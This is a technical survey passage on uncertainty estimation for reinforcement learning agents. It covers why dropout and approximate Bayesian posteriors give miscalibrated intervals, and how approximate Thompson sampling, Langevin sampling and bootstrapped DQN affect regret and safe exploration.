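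A network with a single weight θ shows the size of the problem. Its output is θ with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The data are noisy measurements of an unknown constant. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the measurements happen to average 1. Apart from a constant for the noise, the expected squared error is

0.9 × (1 − θ)² + 0.1 × 1²,

which is smallest at θ = 1. Nine passes in ten return 1 and the tenth returns 0, so the mean is 0.9 and the spread is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The number of measurements, N, appears nowhere in this calculation. With a flat prior, the exact posterior has a spread of 1/√N, which is 0.1 after 100 measurements and 0.01 after 10,000.

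If the output is the sum of d such units, the ratio of spread to mean is √(r/(d(1 − r))), where r is the dropout rate and d is the width of the network. If the measurements average zero, the spread is also zero, even after a single measurement.

Gal and Ghahramani's derivation gives a partial answer, because it makes the weight penalty inversely proportional to the number of data points, N. Osband and colleagues hold the penalty fixed, whereas a designer who follows the derivation would halve it when the data double. But in the linear network, a weaker penalty increases the mean and the spread by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

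A confidence set built on such a spread may never shrink. A constant spread of 0.3 adds 0.09 at every step to the sum of squared spreads in H-UCRL's regret bound, which makes the bound useless. A pessimistic agent with β = 2 would always add 0.6 to its cost estimate, so it would never permit a policy whose estimated cost is within 0.6 of the limit. Osband and colleagues show that posterior sampling with a fixed-rate dropout distribution in place of the posterior can also lose reward at a constant rate, even in a choice between two actions.

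The designer could compensate by reducing β as data arrive. But this would also narrow the intervals in places the agent has never visited.

The lemma concerns exact copies. New examples can change the fitted weights and therefore the dropout spread, which may well fall during learning. But the method does not tie the spread to the amount of evidence.

### A dropout rate learned from the data

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that the rate must fall to zero as data accumulate, and they propose to learn it. When the rate can vary, the divergence from the prior contains a term that ordinary dropout training can ignore because it is constant there. This term is the entropy of the on-off choice,

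H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r),

which is largest at r = ½. It enters the loss with a negative sign and a weight proportional to 1/N. With little data the entropy dominates and pushes the rate towards ½. With a lot of data the misfit dominates, and since random switching adds to the misfit, the rate falls. To adjust r by gradient descent, Gal and colleagues replace the on-off choice with a number between 0 and 1 that is nearly always close to one end.

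This removes the invariance to duplicates, but the new spread need not shrink at the right speed. In the one-weight network, take the weight penalty to be negligible. The learned rate then minimizes N × r/2 − H(r), which gives r = 1/(1 + e^(N/2)). If the measurements still average 1, the spreads are:

| Measurements | Exact posterior | Dropout, r = 0.1 | Dropout, learned r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
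| 10 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

After 100 measurements, the average is typically off by about 0.1, so β would have to be around seven billion to cover the error. The fixed rate leaves the interval too wide, and the learned rate makes it far too narrow.

A single weight is an extreme case, because switching it off destroys the whole prediction. In a wide network each unit matters less, and the dropout rate falls more slowly as data is added. Gal and colleagues fitted networks with three layers of 1,024 units to noisy points on a straight line. The rates were near 0.5 with 10 points and still between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The epistemic spread still fell with more data, and the noise estimate approached its true value. On images of handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers went to zero as the training set grew, while those in the last two changed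 relatively little.

They also tried the method on a reinforcement learning task, balancing a pendulum on a cart. The learned dropout rates and the spread on held-out data both declined over the episodes, and the agent earned the same reward as an earlier agent with a fixed dropout rate of 0.1. They did not check how often the model's intervals contained the true next state.

Osband and colleagues grant that concrete dropout improves the approximation as data accumulate, but they point out that it has no guarantee on how fast it converges or how far it is from exact Bayesian inference. It also poses a problem for an agent that explores, because each dropout rate applies to a whole layer, so data from one region lower the rate for inputs everywhere else.

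### Uncertainty that stops at the next state

Many deep agents learn the value of each state, meaning the total expected reward from that state on, without modelling the environment. They fit each value to the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. A good uncertainty estimate for late states should therefore carry over to the earlier states that lead to them.

Osband and colleagues' second lemma shows that a common training loss prevents this. Suppose the next state's value Y has mean m and standard deviation s, and the agent fits a Gaussian estimate X with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If X and Y are independent, the expected squared error is

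E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − m)² + σ² + s².

The fit cannot change s², but it reduces the other two terms to zero by setting μ = m and σ = 0. The earlier state therefore gets the right mean and no uncertainty.

Suppose room A leads to room B without reward, and B's value is 10 ± 3. The value of A should then also be 10 ± 3. But a fit with σ = 3 has an expected squared error of 18, while a fit with σ = 0 has 9, so training produces 10 ± 0 for A. With β = 2, the upper bound is 16 for B but 10 for A. If another door in A offers a guaranteed reward of 12, an optimistic agent takes it every time and never finds out whether B is worth 16.

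A richer family of distributions does not fix the problem, because the fault lies in the loss. Osband and colleagues observe that most variational methods for reinforcement learning used this loss at the time. One remedy is to fit each sampled network to its own estimate of the next state's value, so that X and Y are no longer treated as independent. The differences between networks then pass back from B to A, as they do in the ensembles with random prior functions that the same paper proposes. Agents that learn a model of the dynamics, like H-UCRL, avoid the problem because they fit one-step predictions to observed next states, and the uncertainty about later states builds up during simulation.

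### Closer to the exact posterior

Bayesian neural networks can also approximate the posterior without dropout. Of the common methods, mean-field variational inference takes the least compute. It gives each weight its own Gaussian, which doubles the number of parameters and leaves out all correlations between weights.

The mean-field approximation can fail badly in wide networks. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a one-dimensional curve to 500 noisy points. With sigmoid units, the network's predictions came from the prior rather than the data once the hidden layer had 1,000 units. This happens because, as earlier theory showed, the best mean-field approximation for sigmoid and similar units converges to the prior as the width grows. With rectified linear units, the same method worked reasonably well.

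Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closer to the exact posterior. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape defined by the posterior density and takes the particle's successive positions as samples. A long enough run samples from the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran it on modern networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), using 512 specialized processors. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they drew 720 samples. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps over the full dataset, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. That is too much for an agent that refits its model after every episode, but the result gives a reference point for faster methods.

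Izmailov and colleagues checked convergence by comparing independent runs. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the variation between runs was close to the variation within them. Some individual weights had clearly not converged, so even these samples are an approximation of the posterior, though probably a good one for predictions.

On ordinary test images, the near-exact posterior was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks and gave more probability to the right answers. Izmailov and colleagues then corrupted the images in 16 ways, including blur and noise, each at five intensities. On the corrupted images, the near-exact posterior was the worst of the methods they tried, and at high intensities a single ordinary network did better. Sharpening the posterior, which moves it away from Bayes' rule, made it more robust to image noise.

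This is a serious problem for the idea that a better posterior would restore the guarantees, because an agent that explores keeps producing unfamiliar inputs. A possible reason is that the training data leave some weights undetermined. The posterior keeps these weights random, which does no harm until the input changes in a way that makes the output depend on them. The near-exact posterior did, however, recognize slightly better than an ensemble that an image came from a different dataset. Recognizing unfamiliar inputs is useful for exploration, but a theorem about intervals also requires the interval at that input to contain the true value.

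Sheinkman and Wade measured the coverage of such intervals. They trained on 370 points from the middle of their curve and tested on 130 points outside that range. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with rectified linear units predicted the curve more accurately than the variational networks, but its intervals were much too narrow, and their coverage in this test was almost zero. The mean-field network with rectified linear units was less accurate but had better coverage. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that their sampler explored too little of the posterior. If so, longer runs might widen the intervals. Their experiments don't show whether this or a fault in the posterior itself made the intervals too narrow.

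### Credible sets and confidence sets

Even perfect sampling from the posterior would not guarantee the calibrated-model condition, because that condition concerns a different property from the one that defines a Bayesian interval. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability given the observed data, whereas a 95% confidence interval contains the fixed true value in 95% of the datasets that could have arisen. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that credible intervals do not in general have this second property, and typically acquire it only in the limit of unlimited data.

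Suppose the prior for an unknown number is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent makes one measurement y with noise of standard deviation 1. Bayes' rule gives the interval y/2 ± 1.39. Averaged over truths drawn from the prior, it contains the truth exactly 95% of the time. For a particular truth, the figures are quite different:

- If the truth is 0, coverage is 99.4%.
- If the truth is 3, coverage is 41%.
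- If the truth is 4, coverage is 11%.

The prior pulls every estimate towards zero, which improves estimates of typical values and worsens estimates of unusual ones. *Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* (2025) finds the same pattern in a neural network trained to output posteriors. In a one-dimensional example, the network's 90% credible sets had far less than 90% coverage for a wide range of true values. The paper corrects this with labelled examples that span the whole range of true values. An agent in a single unknown environment has no such examples unless it has a good simulator.

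Whether the difference matters depends on the proof. The regret bound for posterior sampling averages over environments drawn from the prior, so credible sets suit it if the prior is correct. Proofs for optimistic and pessimistic algorithms concern one fixed environment. If that environment is unusual under the prior, even an exact credible set can exclude it with probability far above δ.

More data reduce the prior's influence. When the true value is 4, coverage rises from 11% to about 93% after 100 measurements. However, the data must bear on the quantity being estimated. A pessimistic agent collects no data from the states it avoids, so its intervals there may still depend on the prior.

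A wrong model is worse than a wrong prior, because extra data can reduce coverage. Suppose the agent assumes that a quantity is the same in every state, when it is 0 in half the states and 1 in the other half. With balanced data, the posterior concentrates on ½ and its spread shrinks towards zero. The error stays at ½, so the interval eventually excludes the true value in every state, even though the agent has applied Bayes' rule exactly. Neural networks are flexible enough that such a crude mistake is unlikely, but assumptions about the noise can fail in a similar way.

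### Coverage in practice

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) ran the largest comparison of average coverage, and one of the oldest, in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*. They tested nominal 95% intervals on nine real regression datasets, splitting each into training and test data 20 times. Dropout coverage averaged about 60%, ranging from 36% on a wine-quality dataset to 92% on one about naval engines. Variational networks did much better, with coverage between 91% and 98%.

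The design of the test probably explains part of dropout's shortfall. Kompa and colleagues took the middle 95% of 200 passes as the interval and compared it with noisy outcomes. They do not mention adding an allowance for noise to the variance of the passes, as Gal and Ghahramani do. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to how often dropout intervals contain the noise-free function.

The variational networks achieved their coverage with wide intervals. On a protein structure dataset, the average width was 2.95 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.91 for dropout. If the outcomes were Gaussian, an interval that ignored the inputs would need a width of 3.92 standard deviations to cover 95% of outcomes.

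Coverage also fell when the inputs changed. On handwritten digits, where each method outputs a set of possible labels, coverage was above 99% for both dropout and variational networks. When Kompa and colleagues rotated the images, average coverage dropped to 55% for dropout and 71% for variational networks. The variational label sets grew from an average of 1.5 digits to 4.9, but this was not enough to maintain coverage.

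A theorem about learning also needs the spread to fall as data arrive. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) tested this on three image datasets. They trained networks of several sizes on growing shares of the data, from 0.5% to 100%, and measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the sampled predictions differed. With dropout at a fixed rate of 0.3, uncertainty fell with every increase in training data on handwritten digits, with 92% of increases on house numbers, and with 77% on CIFAR-10. With ensembles, it fell with only 42% of increases on CIFAR-10.

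So the uncertainty usually falls, even with a fixed dropout rate, but not steadily. Network size had a more consistent and more worrying effect. A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, so it ought to be less certain. But with dropout, uncertainty rose with size in none of the comparisons on the first two datasets and in only 12% of those on CIFAR-10. In the formula for the linear network, the relative spread also shrinks with the square root of the width. Enlarging a network to improve its predictions may therefore narrow its intervals for reasons unrelated to the data.

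Fellaji and colleagues blame poor approximation of the posterior. They prove that under an exact posterior, this measure of uncertainty cannot rise on average when new data arrive. But that average weights possible data by the probability the model assigns them. If the prior is wrong, the model may have assigned low probability to the real data, which can then raise uncertainty even under an exact posterior. Poor approximation is a plausible cause, but the experiment does not prove that it is the only one. Fellaji and colleagues largely restored both properties with an ensemble in which each member slightly favours a different class, which keeps the members' predictions different when data are scarce.

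Newer measurements have not removed the doubts about dropout. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* compares it with Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks on simple regression tasks. Dropout sometimes gave lower uncertainty between and beyond the training points than at them, while the other two methods gave higher uncertainty there. With estimates like dropout's, an optimistic agent would be drawn back to places it already knows, and a pessimistic agent would take the most risk in the places it knows least.

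Researchers have recently looked for Bayesian networks that need less computation but keep most of the benefit. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) treats only some of the weights as random. Over 100 repetitions with fresh data, one of its three designs had coverage similar to that of a fully Bayesian network. The other two were slightly worse, and all three improved as more weights became random. Kompa and colleagues had already found that coverage depends on which partial method is used. Variational inference on the last layer alone gave coverage between 86% and 99%, whereas dropout on the last layer gave 9% to 27%.

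Dropout remains in use because it takes less computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares concrete dropout with an ensemble of ten networks for predicting how a car's bumper beam deforms. The dropout model trained in about 2.6 hours, while the ensemble took about ten hours on a more powerful processor. The study measures coverage as the share of 101 time steps at which the true displacement lies within two standard deviations of the prediction, so it tests only average coverage.

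Confidence intervals that must all hold at once have to be constructed differently. Ben Arie and Gorfine (2024), in *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning*, warn that joining separate 95% intervals produces a band that is too narrow, and they knew of no earlier work on simultaneous bands for deep networks. Their method trains the network 100 times on the original data to average out the randomness of training, then again on many resampled datasets. The resulting band covers a patient's whole survival curve with a stated probability, assuming the network's bias is small. Each band covers only one patient, whereas an agent's confidence set has to hold for every state and action.

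## Thompson sampling from a slightly wrong posterior

The regret proof for posterior sampling relies on an equality that breaks when the posterior is approximate, but this alone does not show that the agent will do badly. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) studied how much reward an agent can lose in a bandit problem when its posterior is only slightly wrong. In each round, the agent picks one of k actions, each with a fixed mean reward, and receives a noisy reward. There are no states. A bandit is the simplest case of reinforcement learning, with episodes of one step, so a guarantee that fails for bandits also fails in general.

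### Measuring how wrong a posterior is

Phan and colleagues measure the error with the α-divergence. For a posterior P with density p and an approximation Q with density q, it is

D_α(P, Q) = (1 − ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx) / (α(1 − α)).

The α-divergence between the posterior P and its approximation Q is zero when the two are equal, and α determines which errors count most. As α approaches 0, the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q, P), the average of log(q/p) over draws from Q. This is large if Q often produces models that have almost no probability under P. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL(P, Q), the average of log(p/q) over draws from P, which is large if Q leaves out models that are likely under P.

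| α | Divergence | Method that tries to minimize it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | KL(Q, P) | Variational inference |
| 1 | KL(P, Q) | Expectation propagation |
| 2 | χ² | χ² variational inference |

Expectation propagation builds its approximation from one simple factor per data point. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, such as the Hamiltonian sampler, do not minimize any of these divergences. Theorists usually measure their error by total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence in either direction is small, total variation is small too.

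If the posterior has several peaks, a method with a small α tends to fit the largest one, so its spread is too narrow. A method with a large α tends to cover all the peaks, but it also puts probability on the gaps between them.

### Too wide and too narrow

Phan and colleagues illustrate both errors with two actions. Action 1 has a mean reward of 0.6 and action 2 a mean of 0.5, with noise of standard deviation 0.2. The agent's prior ranks them in the wrong order, with means of 0.1 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. One agent samples from the exact posterior. A second multiplies the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5, which gives KL(P, Q) ≈ 2, and a third multiplies them by 0.3, which gives KL(Q, P) ≈ 1.5. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds, both agents with distorted posteriors averaged more regret than the exact one.

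The narrow agent rarely tries action 1, the better action. In the first round, the exact agent picks it with probability 13%, while the narrow agent picks it with probability below 0.01%. Trying action 2 soon corrects action 2's estimate from 0.9 to about 0.5 but provides no information about action 1, whose estimate stays at 0.1. At that point, the exact agent would pick action 1 in 21% of rounds, and the narrow agent in about 0.4%.

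The wide agent tries both actions but is slow to use what it learns. After 50 tries of each, the exact agent picks the worse action less than 1% of the time, while the wide agent does so about 29% of the time. Multiplying the spread by 4.5 has roughly the same effect as discarding 95% of the data.

Both agents would recover in a longer run, because the one with the narrow distribution eventually tries action 1 and the other's wide distribution still shrinks as data arrive. The theorems, however, concern errors from which the agent never recovers.

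### Small errors with permanent costs

For any α above 0, Phan and colleagues construct such an error by shifting a little probability between models. They divide the probability of every model in which action 1 is better by a number r slightly above 1, then scale up the other models' probabilities so that the total is 1 again. The agent then picks action 2, the worse action, with probability at least 1 − 1/r, however certain the exact posterior becomes that action 1 is better.

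At α = 1, the divergence never exceeds log r, so an error limit of ε allows the agent to pick the worse action in a fraction 1 − e^(−ε) of all rounds, or about 1% for ε = 0.01. If the actions differ in reward by 0.1, the agent loses about 1,000 units of reward in a million rounds and 2,000 in two million. A smaller ε reduces the loss per round, but regret still grows linearly for any constant ε above zero. Using this distribution in just a tenth of the rounds is enough for linear regret, so the agent cannot compensate by behaving well in the rest.

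For α below 1, the construction instead removes every model in which action 1 is better, so the agent never tries action 1. At α = 0 the divergence is log(1/z), where z is the posterior probability that action 2 is better. New data would normally change z, so Phan and colleagues assume a prior under which the value of action 2 is independent of the difference between the two actions' values.

For example, action 2 could be a robot's usual gait and action 1 a modified gait, where the effect of the modification is independent of the usual gait's speed. Using the usual gait shows how fast it is but not whether the modification would help. If z starts at 0.9, it stays there. In every round, the divergence is log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 and the robot loses the full difference between the gaits.

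In this case the error can be very small only if the prior strongly favours the wrong action. For the divergence to be below 0.01, z must be above 99%. The construction for positive α works for any prior that gives the worse action some chance of being better. When α is between 0 and 1, both kinds of failure are possible.

These theorems show that a small α-divergence does not by itself guarantee sublinear regret. Phan and colleagues say explicitly that low regret remains possible with an approximate posterior. Their constructions use the worst error that the limit on divergence allows, and there is no particular reason to expect a real inference method to produce that error. But a designer who knows only that the divergence is small cannot rule it out.

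### Random actions as a repair

For α at or below 0, Phan and colleagues restore sublinear regret by adding random actions. In round t, the agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability p_t and otherwise samples from its approximate posterior. p_t must go to zero, but its sum over all rounds must be infinite. Setting p_t = 1/t satisfies both conditions and produces only about 14 random actions in a million rounds.

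Because the sum is infinite, the agent tries every action infinitely often. Russo proved in an earlier lemma that the exact posterior then puts probability approaching 1 on the best action. The lemma requires fairly simple reward models, such as Gaussian rewards with known noise and an independent Gaussian prior. When α is at or below 0, the divergence goes to infinity if the approximation keeps a fixed positive probability on actions whose exact posterior probability approaches zero. The error limit keeps the divergence below a constant, so the probability of a wrong choice must go to zero.

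This works for any constant limit on KL(Q, P), however large, but it can be slow. With a limit of 2, the agent may still pick the worse actions 18% of the time when the exact posterior gives them a total probability of one in a million, and 0.9% of the time when that probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem gives no rate for the decline in average regret.

For positive α the repair fails, because the agent keeps picking the worse action even after the exact posterior has identified the best one. In the simulations, random actions likewise did not help the wide agent. They did lower the regret of the narrow agent in the two-action example, and of variational inference and a five-model ensemble on a problem with 50 actions.

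Phan and colleagues also let the exact agent collect the data while the approximate agent chose actions using the same posterior. This greatly reduced the regret of the narrow methods but hardly changed that of the wide one, so the narrow methods' main problem was the data they collected.

### Why the repair conflicts with safety

In a bandit problem, a bad action costs one round. Suppose instead that one of k actions causes permanent damage. The random draws are independent and take that action with probability p_t/k in round t, so the probability that they avoid it through round T is

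(1 − p₁/k)(1 − p₂/k) … (1 − p_T/k) ≤ exp(−(p₁ + … + p_T)/k).

The condition that makes the repair work also makes the sum in the exponent go to infinity, so the agent eventually takes the harmful action with probability 1. With ten actions and p_t = 1/t, the chance of damage from the random draws alone is about 53% after 1,000 rounds, 76% after a million and 88% after a billion.

A faster decline in p_t would limit the risk. With p_t = 1/t², the random draws have at most a 16% chance of ever taking the harmful action. But the sum of the p_t is then finite, so the proof no longer applies. By Russo's lemma, if the agent's probabilities of taking some action have a finite sum, the posterior probability that this action is best never goes to zero. An approximation that avoids the best action could then avoid it forever. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's result about agents that explore until they find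 the best policy relies on a similar fact, that an agent cannot learn what an action does without taking it or getting the information elsewhere.

The designer could exclude harmful actions from the random draws, but that requires knowing which ones they are. A pessimistic agent could draw only from actions it has certified as safe. It would then learn which certified action is best, but its safety would still depend on the confidence intervals used for certification, which is the original problem.

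The conflict is milder if the damage is recoverable and the safety limit applies to expected cost. Suppose the limit is 10, the agent's usual policy costs 9 and a random action costs 100. The agent stays within the limit if its probability p of acting randomly is at most 1/91, or about 1.1%. A schedule that starts at p = 1/91 and declines like 1/t meets the limit in every round, and its probabilities still sum to infinity. This approach requires a reliable bound on the cost of random actions, and it does not help with harm that must never happen.

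### Limiting the error in both directions

Later work showed how to tolerate constant errors without random actions. Moving probability to the worse action makes KL(Q, P) grow without limit as the exact posterior probability that this action is best approaches zero. Removing all probability from the better action makes KL(P, Q) infinite immediately. Limiting both divergences therefore excludes both of Phan and colleagues' constructions.

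Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, used this to prove regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, in bandits with yes-or-no rewards. Their optimistic agent picks the action whose approximate posterior has the highest upper quantile. The usual quantile level rises towards 100% so fast that approximation error can badly distort the quantile, so they raise the level more slowly. They also confirm that regret can grow linearly if only one of the two divergences is limited.

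Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, extended the idea to posterior sampling when reward is a linear function of known features. Their proof requires the samples to be optimistic with at least some constant probability and to stay reasonably close to the estimate, rather than using the equality between the sampled and the true model. The approximation keeps both properties if two α-divergences, one with α above 1 and one with α below 0, stay below ε. Regret then grows at the same rate as with exact sampling, for any finite ε.

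The constants in the regret bound can become much worse. For a Gaussian posterior, the proof starts with a 15.9% probability that a sample is optimistic. With α = 2 and ε = 1, the guaranteed probability falls to about 0.8%. Part of the regret bound is inversely proportional to this probability, so that part becomes 19 times as large.

This is the most favourable result for approximate posteriors, because the error never has to disappear. But it is hard to apply to a neural network, because checking the assumption requires the exact posterior, which the designer doesn't have. Some common approximations also clearly violate the assumption. For example, a five-network ensemble gives zero probability to any action that none of its members prefers. If the exact posterior gives that action a 3% chance of being best, every divergence with α at or above 1 is infinite.

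### Langevin sampling

The error can also shrink as data arrive. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) uses a counterexample to show how fast it must shrink. Two actions have mean rewards of 1 and 0. After n tries of the worse action, its approximate posterior returns the value 2 with probability 1/nᵃ and is otherwise exact. The regret then grows at least as fast as T^(1−a). An error that falls like 1/√n gives regret of at least order √T, and only an error that falls like 1/n is compatible with the logarithmic regret of exact sampling.

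Mazumdar and colleagues obtain logarithmic regret with Langevin sampling. The agent starts from its previous sample and takes small steps, each of which moves the parameters towards higher posterior probability and adds Gaussian noise to keep them from settling at the peak. After enough steps, the parameters are approximately a sample from the posterior. One new observation changes the posterior only slightly, so a fixed number of steps per round is enough, and each step can use a fixed amount of data. The steps must shrink as data accumulate.

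Their agent also widens the posterior by adding noise to the finished sample. The proof needs this even when the posterior is exact, because an early run of bad luck can make the best action look poor, and an agent sampling from a narrow posterior would rarely correct the mistake.

The proof assumes that the posterior is log-concave, so it has a single peak and falls away steadily on all sides. A neural network's posterior does not have this shape. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function they compute, so the posterior generally has many separate peaks. A Langevin sampler may stay near one of them for a very long time.

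Newer work carries the method from bandits to reinforcement learning but keeps some version of this restriction. In linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Langevin sampling of the value function achieves regret of order √K over K episodes. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends such guarantees to agents that optimize a policy directly. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) combines each Langevin step with the current parameter estimate. According to the paper, uncontrolled sampling errors can cause too much or too little exploration. Goo and Hong's 2026 optimal regret bound also covers environments whose transitions are a linear mixture of known models, but only with exact posterior samples.

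### The Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown

*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) is the main early experiment on neural posteriors in Thompson sampling. It used contextual bandits, where the agent sees a set of features before each choice. The tasks came from eight real datasets, including mushroom descriptions, forest-cover records and joke ratings. All the neural methods used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and most trained it briefly after every 20 choices. The experiment ran each task 50 times and compared about 50 versions of the algorithms. Most methods had three versions, one with settings chosen by guesswork and two tuned on different datasets.

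| Method | Mean rank of its versions (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior for a linear model | 13.9–18.1 |
| Exact linear posterior on a network's last layer | 17.4–22.4 |
| Dropout | 20.3–30.5 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 22.4–22.9 |
| Ordinary network with occasional random actions | 23.2–24.4 |
| Ordinary network, always greedy | 28.7–30.7 |
| Gaussian process | 31.8 |
| Variational inference on all weights | 34.4–39.8 |
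| Expectation propagation and related methods | 44.3–47.0 |
| Uniformly random choice | 51.0 |

The linear model did best on average, even though it could not fit some of the tasks. On Statlog, a dataset where one action is best about 80% of the time, the linear model's regret was about 7% of that of random choice. NeuralLinear, which trains a network and then applies exact Bayesian linear regression to its last-layer features, reached about 1% or less. Its uncertainty estimate does not include uncertainty about the features.

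Variational inference did worse than an ordinary greedy network. Riquelme and colleagues found evidence that this was due much more to unfinished optimization than to the choice of divergence, which the theory of α-divergences suggests would hurt performance by making the posterior narrow. In a linear model, where they could compute the best variational approximation exactly, that approximation performed almost as well as the exact posterior. The version trained by gradient descent did worse and improved slowly with more training, and an agent that must act every few seconds has little time to train.

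The linear models also allow a direct comparison between posteriors that are too narrow and too wide. A diagonal approximation ignores correlations between parameters. If two parameters each have a spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, minimizing KL(Q, P) narrows each spread to 0.44. Minimizing KL(P, Q) keeps both at 1, but the spread of their difference becomes 1.41 instead of 0.45, so the agent often samples implausible combinations. Across the datasets, the narrow approximation had mean ranks of 14.3 to 17.7, close to those of the exact posterior, while the wide one had mean ranks of 27.9 to 33.1.

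Riquelme and colleagues also explain why the distance between the approximate and exact posterior can be misleading. An agent stuck on one action collects a lot of data about it, so both posteriors agree on that action and stay near the prior for all the others. The distance is then small even though the agent may be losing reward in every round. This resembles Phan and colleagues' construction for α below 1.

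The average ranks are a weaker measure of exploration than they seem, because many of the tasks needed little of it, and the randomness of gradient descent often provided enough. Dropout's results are also confounded, because dropout changes both training and exploration, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

To test exploration more directly, Riquelme and colleagues designed the wheel bandit. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four usually give 1.0, but when the features fall in a thin outer ring, one of them gives 50. NeuralLinear was probably the best method on this task, with almost ten times less regret than the ordinary, bootstrapped and dropout networks. The bootstrapped networks may have failed because they made mostly similar predictions and kept choosing the safe action.

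### Newer comparisons

Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, repeated this kind of comparison with Langevin methods. With neural networks, Langevin sampling had lower average regret than two simpler methods on only two of six datasets. One simpler method takes occasional random actions, and the other, NeuralUCB, adds an optimistic bonus based on the network's last layer. On the forest-cover data, regret was 7,594 for Langevin sampling, 4,629 for the random-action method and 4,798 for NeuralUCB. Results varied a lot between runs, so small differences mean little.

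They also tested "feel-good" Thompson sampling, which shifts the posterior towards models that predict high rewards. With exact posteriors and linear rewards, this change gives the best possible regret rate, which ordinary Thompson sampling does not reach. In the neural experiments, it mostly made no difference or made performance worse. On the census income data, average regret rose from 2,457 to 3,505. Anand and Liaw suggest that noisy training already provides enough exploration and that the shift towards high rewards pushes the sampler into regions where the model is wrong.

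Even in linear problems, being closer to the exact posterior did not reliably mean lower regret. With 20 parameters, Langevin sampling had a regret of 63, compared with 115 for exact linear Thompson sampling. A Langevin variant that saves computation by estimating gradients from small batches had a regret of 73. With 40 parameters, the variant's average regret jumped to more than 19,000, while standard Langevin sampling had 129.

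Bandits also leave out the hardest part of exploration, carrying out a long plan whose reward comes only at the end. Riquelme and colleagues suggested trying NeuralLinear on full reinforcement learning, and Bayesian Deep Q-Networks apply the same idea to a deep agent's value estimates. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) tested these networks on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent finds the large reward only if it makes the right move at every step, and the networks did not solve it. A likely reason is that the regression treats the estimated value of the next state as an ordinary observation, so uncertainty about the distant reward isn't passed back to the value estimate for the first move.

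## Bootstrapped ensembles with random prior functions

An ensemble of value estimates can carry uncertainty about DeepSea's distant reward back to the first move if each member learns from its own predictions. Engineers used such ensembles in video games for years before anyone proved a useful regret bound for even a simplified version.

### Bootstrapped DQN

A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the total reward to expect after each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, replaced the single estimate with several, produced by separate "heads" on a shared network:

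1. Random draws decide which heads train on which data.
2. Each head trains towards the observed reward plus its own estimate of the next state's value.
3. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a head at random and follows it until the episode ends.

Training each head on its own target avoids the zero-variance problem, so the heads' disagreement about a late state carries over to earlier ones. Following one head for a whole episode imitates posterior sampling and lets the agent carry out a long plan.

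The first tests used a chain of N states, with a modest reward near the start and a larger one at the far end. An agent that explores by random single steps needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average to learn this task, which is more than 500,000 for N = 30. Each agent had 2,000 episodes. Only bootstrapped DQN's learning time grew slowly with the length of the chain. Picking a new head at every step and combining all the heads into one policy both worked much less well.

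On 49 Atari games, an agent with ten heads reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, though its peak scores were similar. Changing the share of data each head saw made little difference, so every head trained on all the data to save computation. The Atari agent therefore did no bootstrapping in the statistical sense. Its heads differed because they started from different random weights, and their separate targets probably amplified the differences.

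Based on their analysis of linear models, Osband and colleagues expected the method to work as long as the heads stayed optimistic, or at least as spread out as the correct posterior. Random starting weights seemed to provide enough spread in these tests, but Osband and colleagues warned in the 2016 paper that they will not always do so.

### A fixed random function for each member

Resampling the data cannot represent uncertainty about things the agent has never seen. If every observed reward is zero, every resampled dataset also contains only zero rewards. All the heads can then learn to predict zero, even in states the agent has not visited.

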